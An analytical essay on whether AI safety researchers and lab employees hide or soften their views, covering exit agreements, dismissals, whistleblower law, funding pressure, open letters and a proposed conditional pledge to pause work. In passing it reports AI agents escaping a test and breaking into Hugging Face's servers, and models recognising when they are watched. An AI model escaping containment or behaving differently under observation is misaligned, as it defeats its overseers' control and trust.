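Philosophers offer a useful comparison because they argue for a living and most of their disagreements carry little moral stigma. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (David Bourget and David Chalmers, 2014) reports a 2009 survey sent to 1,972 academic staff at 99 leading philosophy departments, of whom 931 answered. It asked for their positions on 30 central questions, such as whether there is a god and whether free will is compatible with determinism. In the companion PhilPapers metasurvey, philosophers predicted how the answers would divide.

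The predictions were quite inaccurate. They are a cleaner test than AE Studio's because respondents estimated percentages for a defined group, and nearly half of its members had stated their actual views. Non-response could still account for part of the error.

Philosophers rarely lose jobs for taking the less popular side on free will, so fear of isolation probably doesn't explain their errors about each other's views across all 30 questions. They mostly read and meet people in their own specialty, and they may remember the most striking positions better than the most common ones. Safety researchers with the same habits would make similar mistakes. So when researchers misjudge their colleagues' opinions, that is weak evidence that anyone is hiding theirs.

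Officials and funders often ask a few well-connected people what "the community" thinks. The metasurvey suggests that even insiders can misjudge this, and the AE Studio survey suggests that their accuracy depends on the topic. An interviewer will probably learn more by asking each person for their own view.

### A list that stayed private

A 2022 exchange on LessWrong shows what it can be like to withhold disagreement. That June, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder and one of the first people to work on AI alignment, published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher, replied with a list of points on which he agreed and disagreed.

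A mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research commented under Christiano's reply, mentioning having privately written a list of disagreements when Yudkowsky's post came out, many of which matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" and wondered whether people had worried about how others would receive their disagreement until Christiano went first. He thought the same thing had happened on the other side, and that the tone of discussion about AI had changed quickly once someone was willing to say that everybody was going to die.

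Another user answered that Yudkowsky had a "blind spot" about being a community leader. The user argued that if a very respected person writes a long, angry post calling other people's attempts useless, those people stop proposing anything because they do not want to add noise or look stupid. Several others agreed. One said that a comment disagreeing with Yudkowsky had to be much better to get a hearing on the site than one agreeing with him.

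The student then listed the reasons for staying silent in order of importance, trying to give the true ones rather than the flattering ones. The first was the effort of turning private notes into a proper post. The second was the fear that readers would dismiss it as the work of a "self-impressed newcomer", a greater concern than usual because the student was about to change careers. Third, the student had expected someone better established to write a better reply, which Christiano did. The last two were general anxiety about posting and then the worry that a reply would sound too angry.

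This list includes fear for one's reputation, as Noelle-Neumann and Kuran would both predict, but laziness comes first. The expectation that somebody else would do the job resembles the Hong Kong students' reason for staying at home. The student did not obviously feel outnumbered, and feeling junior seems to have been enough to keep them silent. Someone who saw only the silence could not have told these motives apart, and might have mistaken it for agreement with Yudkowsky.

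The thread cannot show how common any of this was. The problem may look bigger than it was because people with a grievance about the site's culture had the most reason to comment, or smaller because people too intimidated to comment are missing. The student was also explaining past behaviour in public to the person whose standing was in question. But one user saw Yudkowsky's bluntness as a reason to take a plan to him before anyone else, reasoning that somebody who made so little effort to seem professional was probably giving an honest opinion.

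## What employers, funders and peers make costly to say

The student who kept a list of disagreements private would have risked some embarrassment by sharing it. People who already work in the field can lose a salary, shares, a grant or the goodwill of whoever reviews their next application. Kuran's model counts all of these as reputational costs, but which ones a person risks depends on what she says. An employee may feel free to say that AI could kill everyone but be afraid to say that her own company's monitoring doesn't work.

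### Exit agreements and anonymous signatures

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo was leaving OpenAI in 2024, he had to choose between shares worth nearly $2 million and the freedom to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI, and that the company backed down after the press covered the story. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed, so outsiders could not tell which former employees were silent because they had signed it.

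A contract that stops former employees from criticizing a company makes their silence almost useless as evidence. Suppose half of the people who leave have serious criticisms, and 40% of these critics would speak up if they were free to. Without the contract, an outsider who hears nothing from one former employee can lower their estimate of the chance that this person is a critic from 50% to about 38%. If the contract keeps 98% of the critics quiet, the same silence lowers the estimate only to 49.5%.

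The agreements restricted criticism of one company. A former employee who had signed one could still give a high estimate of the chance of catastrophe in a survey, but would have had to be careful when asked which laboratory handled safety worst.

OpenAI told former staff in May 2024 that it would not cancel their shares, and released most of them from the promise. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), they asked AI companies to support a culture of open criticism and not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

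Eleven of the 13 signatories came from OpenAI. Five of the seven who had left the company gave their names, but none of the four who still worked there did. If the five had been chosen at random from the eleven, all of them would have been former employees about one time in 22. The sample is tiny, but it fits the explanation that people still paid by OpenAI had more to fear. The four current employees withheld their names but still made their view public. Nobody knows how many of their colleagues agreed but wouldn't sign even anonymously.

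In August 2024, Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment. If he was right, OpenAI's published papers would make its researchers seem less worried than they were, though an anonymous survey of the same people might not have had this problem.

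### Three dismissals in October 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive a few weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, and think remaining staff will decide for themselves why she was dismissed.

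The dismissals that became public in October drew much more attention. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni all worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

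OpenAI fired three safety researchers and called the matter a "breach of trust". The company said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

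Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had done it. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, adds that the company was working out its policies for the investigation as it went along. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for that access to be removed. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

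Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has good reason to keep its model designs secret, and dismissed employees have good reason to present themselves as wronged. But the effect on other staff depends mostly on whether they understand what the three did wrong. Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that was normal a month earlier is now grounds for dismissal, everyone has to guess what is allowed. Staff will then probably avoid some things that are allowed. A researcher might still tell outsiders that new models are harder to monitor, but stop explaining how she knows.

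The three researchers say their former colleagues are already afraid to speak. They had been gone only about a week when they wrote this, and they gave no examples of anyone who had held back. They also wrote that until then staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and 394 OpenAI employees had signed the Pacing the Frontier letter that summer. If the researchers are right about both the old culture and the new fear, what OpenAI staff said before October 2026 is better evidence of their beliefs than what they have said since.

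Employees can also speak frankly without the public hearing about it. On 29 October, twenty Democratic House members wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the dismissals. According to Constantin, they repeated a *New York Times* claim that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. When OpenAI replied to an earlier letter from Congress in August, it did not mention these warnings. Anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have missed the employees' dissent.

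### What staff say with and without their names

Employees of AI companies were still talking to journalists in November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were.

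Two dozen people are too few to show how common these worries are at companies with thousands of employees. A reporter looking into alarm will mostly hear from alarmed people, and anonymous sources can exaggerate without damaging their reputations. In response, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

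Still, some employees warned about AI under their own names. Anthropic's alignment lead had written publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. OpenAI's Daniel Selsam warned the same month that models increasingly know when people are watching them, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). The complaints that executives were out of touch came from people who stayed anonymous. This suggests that by late 2026 employees could express alarm about AI at fairly little risk, perhaps because their chief executives were doing it too, but that criticizing those executives was still risky. A survey that asks laboratory staff only how worried they are about AI would miss what they think of their executives, which is the more sensitive subject.

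### What whistleblower law covers

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. The Right to Warn signatories complained that these laws didn't help them, because many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some of those dangers. It bars developers of the most powerful AI models from punishing covered employees for reporting a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It also bars developers from using contracts to prevent such reports. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The largest developers must also give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

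Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of protected people and weakened other safeguards. The final act covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include most safety researchers at these companies, but perhaps not an engineer on another team who discovers such a risk.

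Covered employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act on the report. The act doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so it would probably not protect someone who sent material to them. It offers even less protection to a researcher who tells a pollster that her employer's safety strategy is hopeless, because that is an opinion rather than a report of a specific danger. In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen its proposals for a federal law.

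### The price of annoying a funder

Researchers outside the companies depend more on grantmakers. Coefficient Giving, the field's dominant funder, made 226 grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. If an applicant for a grant of that size thinks that publicly criticising Coefficient Giving would raise the chance of refusal by five percentage points, the criticism has an expected cost of $90,000. If other funders would step in after four out of five refusals, the cost drops to $18,000. Having one dominant funder therefore makes criticism more expensive even if every grantmaker is fair-minded, as long as applicants suspect otherwise.

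Coefficient Giving's dominance may be shrinking. In 2025 it provided 82% of the combined giving by itself, Longview Philanthropy, the OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic, a smaller funder. Forecasts for 2026 put its share at 59%, largely because Longview expects to give $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation is starting to make grants. Coefficient Giving's own donors are also becoming more varied. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the money it directed from donors other than its main backers more than doubled, across all the causes it supports.

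Donors who give through the same organisation rely on the same staff. Dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety over the next several years, and only a few advisers can vet projects for them. A researcher who offends one adviser may lose access to several donors at once. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, so its grantees may hesitate to criticise the company.

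In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper that criticised the dominant approach to studying existential risk. Cremer wrote that some colleagues had tried to stop its publication, largely for fear of offending funders who favoured that approach. In her account, the pressure came from colleagues' guesses about how funders would react, and no funder had made a threat.

People who run effective altruism organisations say they welcome criticism, and in 2022 some of them offered $100,000 in prizes for it. Prizes may well encourage essays about the movement's general faults, but they do little to help a grantee say that her grantmaker's favourite research agenda is a waste of money when she needs that grantmaker to renew her funding. A funder surveying grantees would want to know her opinion of the agenda, but that is the opinion she has most reason to soften.

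### A job offer withdrawn over politics

In a widely discussed case from 2026, Resolution, which does alignment research, withdrew a job offer to Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher. Ngo had posted controversial political views online and planned to run a course that covered race, among other subjects. By his account, Resolution's leaders worried that hiring him would make it harder to recruit other researchers, and one of them said that equally provocative left-wing posts would have led to the same decision.

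Resolution's plan included automating alignment research. During the interviews Ngo had also given it a document expressing concern about such attempts, and it still made him the offer. The case shows that someone can lose a job in AI safety over political statements, but if anything it suggests that this employer tolerated disagreement about alignment strategy. Ngo does not intend to become less outspoken, but he thinks such decisions make frankness riskier for younger researchers with less money.

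Ngo recalls many occasions at OpenAI when staff urged colleagues to be careful to preserve their political capital. He thinks they were mostly scared of making Altman angry. He saw this happen, but he is guessing at their motive.

### Do peers push towards calm or towards alarm?

In the 2023 essay "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy", Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture accused many people concerned about AI risk of hiding how radical their views were. They argued that these people privately wanted to stop the race to build AGI but publicly supported milder measures, such as companies' voluntary safety policies. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a friendlier version of the case in 2025. He urged people to say plainly what they believe about the danger, and argued that listeners take a warning more seriously when the speaker doesn't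 seem embarrassed by it.

Leahy, Alfour and Soares all know many people in the field, so their impressions deserve some weight. But they relied largely on private conversations, and people who favour a halt probably hear more from others who do. A researcher who supports a halt in principle can also, without lying, choose to campaign for a weaker law because it has a chance of passing.

Other critics think the field exaggerates. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They object that its theory could fit any behaviour, since an AI that acts kindly might be hiding its motives. They also argue that developers have made language models much more controllable by releasing them, finding problems and fixing them. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and critics tell them that their work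 there will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer too.

Their essay is about whether the pessimists are right, and they don't accuse safety researchers of hiding optimism. That possibility came up after a reader reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter believed that many people in the community accepted Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, and added that if most of them thought it was wrong, more should say so. Others defended using logic to argue about systems that don't exist yet. Another was willing to bet up to $10,000 against forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon, which is a good way to show that scepticism is sincere.

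AE Studio's 2024 survey suggests that some researchers may be hiding their optimism. Respondents thought the alignment community was more pessimistic about progress than they were themselves, and people who believe this might well keep their hopes private. But someone at a safety organisation who concludes that the danger is small may instead leave for another job. A survey of safety researchers would then miss that person's view even if every respondent answered honestly.

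The two pressures can also act on the same researcher, since a risk estimate of 20% may sound far-fetched to a minister and complacent at a workshop where everyone else seems to say 60%. Peer pressure may therefore not push "the field" in a single direction.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics suspect that companies warn about AI because it is good for business. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, said in 2023 that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the threat. The New Voice of Ukraine reports that President Trump has since called demands for a slowdown a "hoax".

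The suspicion is most plausible when it concerns companies. A firm that says its models are too powerful to release is also advertising their power, and Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public when Mills published. The suspicion is less convincing when it concerns safety staff. Employees who want to stop training new models are asking for something that could lower the value of their own shares, and Kokotajlo was prepared to lose almost $2 million. Such sacrifices are good evidence that a person believes a warning, but not that the warning is correct.

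### Who actually changed what they said?

A threat distorts public debate only if somebody responds to it, and most of the evidence stops short of showing this.

| Case | Cost to the speaker | Change in what anyone said |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Nearly $2 million at stake for one researcher | Likely among those who signed; Kokotajlo refused |
| Right to Warn letter | Signatories feared retaliation | Six people withheld their names, but not their views |
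| October 2026 dismissals | Three jobs, for disputed reasons | The three say colleagues are afraid; no example given |
| Cremer and Kemp's paper | Conflict with colleagues | None in the decision to publish, since the paper appeared |
| Ngo's job offer | One job, because of political statements | None; Ngo intends to stay outspoken |
| Leahy and Alfour's essay | None documented | Alleged, from private conversations |
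| *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* | None documented | None |

This record probably leaves out the people whom pressure affected most. Kokotajlo, Cremer and Ngo are in it because they spoke, while someone who signed an exit agreement and kept to it is missing. The record may also overrepresent employees who think their company is reckless, since they can go to a regulator, a member of Congress or a reporter. An employee who thinks her colleagues' fears are overblown has no obvious place to take that view, and few newspapers would be interested in it.

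## Open letters, resignations and sudden shifts in public statements

The signatures on an open letter show how many people accepted one particular wording, but not how many rejected it, ignored it or never saw it. Employees who think their colleagues' fears are overblown rarely get an open letter to sign, and even if they did, it would list only its supporters.

Suppose that *a* is the share of a group that agrees with a letter, and *q* is the share of those people who sign it. If nobody signs without agreeing, the share of the whole group that signs is

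*s* = *aq*

If 4% of a company's staff sign an open letter, the whole staff may agree with it, or only 8% may agree and half of those signed. The count shows only that at least 4% agree. Some of the others disagree, but some may be afraid to sign, too busy or indifferent, or may never have been asked.

### The statements of 2023 and 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement included no probability estimate or policy proposal, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign it.

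The Center asked signatories to confirm their work email addresses by email. Some people missed the email at first, and staff still had to examine submissions that might be fake. The organisers also left out supporters they didn't consider prominent enough, because they thought this would give the statement more authority.

Only employees of companies developing the most advanced AI could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

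The statement's website later listed 1,171 signatories. A launch-day copy by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, has 1,134, of whom 267 (24%) were anonymous. By 2 August the number had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Recruiters, salespeople and a network engineer also signed. Many safety researchers did too, but the total doesn't show how many.

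Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) refers to 1,273 "verified signatories" but doesn't explain how anyone verified them. One OpenAI employee, known online as Roon, reported signing with a real name and said the organisers had chosen to display the pseudonym. Readers have to trust the organisers completely about the quarter of signatories who are anonymous.

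The AI researcher Andrew Trask estimated what share of staff had signed the open letter by the evening of the launch. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees, from LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
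| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

These numbers are rough because Trask counted signatures by searching the website for company names, and LinkedIn headcounts depend on what people put in their profiles. The third row seems to divide signatures from all of Google by the staff of DeepMind alone. The signatories include a security officer at Google Cloud, so the share of DeepMind's own staff was probably below 1.9%. The share among well-known researchers was much higher than 4%, as Mowshowitz points out, but nobody has published a figure for safety researchers.

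Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. They may have been three times as likely to agree with the letter, or equally likely to agree but three times as likely to sign. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other co-founders had signed, which must have made signing feel safer there. The absence of OpenAI's Sam Altman from the launch-day list doesn't mean he disagreed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he said on a podcast at about the same time that AI development might have to be paced.

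Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement within about a day. After that, an employee could sign it to please an employer, so a signature might not show agreement. This pressure would make support look larger than it was. Fear had the opposite effect on the Right to Warn letter, because it kept names off.

### How much each name reveals

Organisers can attract more signatures with a vaguer text, but each signature is then weaker evidence of what the signatory thinks. On launch day, 70 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had added personal comments, which show how much people who accept the same sentence can disagree.

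The Decoder concluded from signatories' comments that signing the statement does not mean agreement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to slow down to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought an indefinite ban on AI development might be needed soon. But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that slowing AI down could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned slowdown would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead.

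Only 6% of signatories had commented by then, and people with unusual views or reservations may have been more likely to explain themselves. The comments show a wide range of opinion, but not how many people held each view.

Nate Soares, who went through the statement clause by clause, thought the phrase "emerging risks" would make readers think of AI models breaking into other companies' computers, while some signatories had the end of humanity in mind. He would have preferred an explicit option to stop before automated research got out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred Soares's version, but thought many people would not have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it, and that the ambiguity was deliberate and wise. Both can be right, since Soares was judging how candid the statement was and Mowshowitz how useful it would be. But the ambiguity makes it harder to tell what the signatories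 believe.

A list of 1,171 names can't be compared by length alone with the shorter list that a blunter letter might have attracted. If 300 people had signed a call to stop training new models, their signatures would have been much stronger evidence of their views on alignment strategy.

### What signatories tell each other

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate as AI research speeds up. This reason is unusual and differs from wanting to inform outsiders.

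Suppose the research heads of two rival companies would each like to slow down, but only if the other does. A pollster interviews them in confidence and tells a minister what both said. The minister now knows both views, but the research heads have learned nothing about each other and keep racing. If the pollster then privately tells each what the other thinks, neither knows whether the other has also been told. Each may therefore expect the other to keep racing as a precaution, and do the same. If both sign the same open letter, each can see the other's name and knows that the other can see hers.

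A confidential survey can thus be excellent for a funder but useless for coordination. Conversely, even if every AI researcher and minister already knew that many people at AI companies were worried, a public statement saying so could still make it easier to act on those worries.

Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, hoped for more than Schulman did. Klingner wrote that coordination would become possible once people at all the companies, in China as well as America, saw that the others also wanted to slow down. But the statement that many employees signed made it common knowledge only that they wanted the option of slowing down. Peter Wildeford, who works on policy at the AI Policy Network and had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A reader who thought all 1,171 signatories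 wanted a slowdown would have a false second-order belief, and if most readers thought so, the statement would have created pluralistic ignorance instead of correcting it.

Anonymous signatures help less with coordination. They add to the total, but a researcher can't learn from an entry like "Anonymous — Google" whether her own manager would support her.

### September 2026

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a blog post calling it risky to race towards AI systems that build their own improved successors. He favoured voluntary steps by AI companies to slow down, and binding rules that might make them all do so.

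Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he researched how to train AI models, not safety. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. (Some reports date the post a day earlier or later, but all put it after Pachocki's.) Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he also claimed many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private.

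Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, another leader of safety research there, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Joe Benton, a third Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Fortune (2026).

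Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that several chief executives had followed with calls for a slowdown by 15 September. Amodei called for one that month, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. This makes it hard to dismiss his fear as marketing, but it doesn't make him a reliable witness to what others think. To check his claim about softened language, an outsider would need to compare what the same executives said in public and in private. Hubinger and Marks supported him more directly on the fear than on the softened language. Even if executives choose milder words in interviews, they may be doing so out of tact or strategy rather than falsifying their preferences.

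Coxon said that staff at OpenAI, by contrast, had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If he was right, there was alarm inside Anthropic that the public wasn't hearing about, but many people at OpenAI weren't very alarmed.

### Did people reveal old views or form new ones?

The people who spoke out in September may have long held these views and only then felt able to voice them. This would be an opinion cascade, in which Pachocki's post made it easier for Coxon to speak, and Coxon's post made it easier for Hubinger. Alternatively, they may have changed their minds because AI was improving faster than they had expected and AI models had begun breaking into real companies.

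As with signatures, the number of people who voice alarm depends on both how many are alarmed and how likely they are to speak. If that number rises fivefold, the share who are alarmed may have stayed at 50% while their chance of speaking rose from 2% to 10%, or the share may have risen from 10% to 50% while the chance of speaking stayed at 10%. Both would produce the same number of public statements, so telling them apart requires other kinds of evidence.

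| Evidence | If old views came out | If views changed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier anonymous surveys | About as much alarm as in later public statements | Less alarm |
| Private forecasts with dates | High estimates of risk before the summer | Estimates that rise after new models and incidents |
| Past public statements | Silence or milder words from people who were already worried | Milder words that people meant at the time |
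| Who speaks first | People with the least to lose | People who saw the new models or incidents up close |

Anonymous surveys recorded this worry years earlier. In 2022, AI Impacts found that the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, or 10% when the question specified losing control of AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, notes that the second figure is close to Hubinger's. But Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years and the survey question set no such limit, so Hubinger's is more alarming than the comparison suggests. The leaders who gave a median of 25% in February 2026 answered months before the summer's incidents. None of these surveys specifically sampled AI company staff or asked the same people again later, so they can't show whether anyone's estimate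 rose.

Dated private forecasts would be better evidence. If Hubinger and a hundred colleagues had written down their estimates in January 2026 and again in September, comparing them would nearly settle whether beliefs in that group had changed. AI companies may well have such records in old emails and internal polls, but no company is known to have published them. Recollections are a poor substitute because, as Kuran warned, people have reasons to revise them after opinion has shifted.

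Past public statements suggest that the fear was not a secret. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed the extinction statement more than three years earlier, and Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Pachocki had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Their language was much stronger in September, but the July text was a compromise that had to suit more than a thousand people. Hubinger could have believed the same thing in both months but only been able to write it in September.

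The case for changed views rests on the events in between. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training. Anthropic also paused training while it investigated its own incidents. Pausing training is expensive, so it is better evidence of a change of mind than an interview.

Many signatories said they were surprised. Matthew Rahtz had spent three years testing AI's abilities at Google and still found the recent pace "a shock". Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wished they were harder. Mowshowitz wrote that before the Hugging Face break-in he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, and that afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might need to halt. Axios' reporters had talked for months with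 dozens of people at AI companies and found them "increasingly" frightened. If the sources were equally frank throughout those months, their private views were changing.

But the same incidents also made it easier to speak publicly. A researcher who had worried for years could now point to a break-in that her own company had confirmed, instead of to a theoretical argument. She would then start talking right after the incident and give it as her reason, just as someone who had changed her mind would. The timing and the stated reasons are therefore weak evidence for either explanation.

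The belief that AI might kill everyone was old, and many who voiced it in September had voiced some version of it before. Views on what to do about it changed more. In July, Wildeford said the signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause, and the statement asked only for tools. Within seven weeks, leaders of the same companies wanted a slowdown. The incidents probably persuaded some of them. Others may have favoured a slowdown all along and waited until their rivals might agree to one, since a company that slows down alone falls behind.

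These public statements come from people who chose to speak. Fortune counted at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety at leading AI companies since 2023, and Coxon's differed from the others because senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed him. Those three colleagues are a tiny part of a company with more than 5,000 employees. Anyone there who thought Coxon was exaggerating had little reason to publicly challenge a post that already had more than 115 million views. Marks's remark about senior staff is a judgement about other people's beliefs, which alignment researchers have misjudged before. An anonymous survey that asked for job level could easily test the remark.

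### Promises that depend on other people

Marks also said that companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors. Someone who thinks this way may want to stop only if everyone else does. Unlike an ordinary letter, a conditional pledge lets them express this view, because it binds those who sign only if enough others join.

In May 2026, the LessWrong post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a conditional pledge for employees of AI companies. Each would promise to stop work on making AI more capable for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every leading company made the same promise. The post didn't specify either number. Its initial list of companies was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Participants could take unpaid leave, walk out, or keep working but only on safety. The post proposed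 starting with a survey asking employees whether they would sign any version and, if not, why.

Such a pledge could overcome the gap in thresholds that stops dissent from spreading in Kuran's example of ten people, where nobody is willing to speak second. If each person could promise to speak provided that nine did, the nine people with thresholds of 80% or less could all sign, and dissent would rise from 10% to 90% at once. Under Granovetter's rule, an ordinary cascade that starts from silence stops at the lowest level where *F*(*r*) = *r*, while a pledge can take the group straight to a higher such level.

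The trigger in the proposal is much harder to meet, because the least willing company decides whether it is met. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing from *Pacing the Frontier*, so if the more than one thousand July signatures had been pledges, they would have bound nobody, even with *N* set at 1. Dropping the reluctant companies would make the trigger easier to reach but would give those companies a lead. One commenter on the post estimated that the companies they considered untrustworthy were only two to five months behind, so a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to take part.

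Participants would sign with their real names, which the organisers would keep secret unless the pledge was triggered. Until then, a website would show only the number of pledges at each company, under labels such as "Org A". This should encourage people who are afraid to go first. But someone who knew roughly how many staff each company had and how worried they were might guess which company each label stood for.

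The hardest problem is checking who works where. The organisers of the 2023 statement could send a message to a signatory's work address, but the employer owns that address and may be able to see the message. The pledge proposal's author doubted that any method of authenticating a work email was free of risk, and had no solution. Without checks, outsiders could inflate the numbers, but checks would create a list of staff prepared to stop work, which could leak to their employer. The organisers would also have to let people withdraw when they changed jobs. The author thought the opening survey would probably need approval from a research ethics board too, because it would ask identifiable people about sensitive beliefs.

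According to the proposal, even an untriggered pledge would send a stronger signal than an open letter, because participants would be offering to make a sacrifice. The strength of that signal depends on how likely they think the pledge is to be triggered. Someone who promises three months without pay but sees a 1% chance of having to deliver would lose, on average, less than one day's pay. Early signers would therefore risk little unless their pledges leaked, and people could sign just to push the total up. The total would become more informative as it approached the trigger.

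A low total would be harder to interpret. The author suggests it could strengthen the case for government action by showing that researchers are reluctant to act by themselves. But a worried employee might refuse for many reasons. A foreign researcher on an American work visa who lost her job would have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and staff at Chinese companies could face trouble with the state. Others may be unable to afford months without pay, or may think that progress depends more on computing power than on researchers, so a walkout would achieve little. Some may not trust the website.

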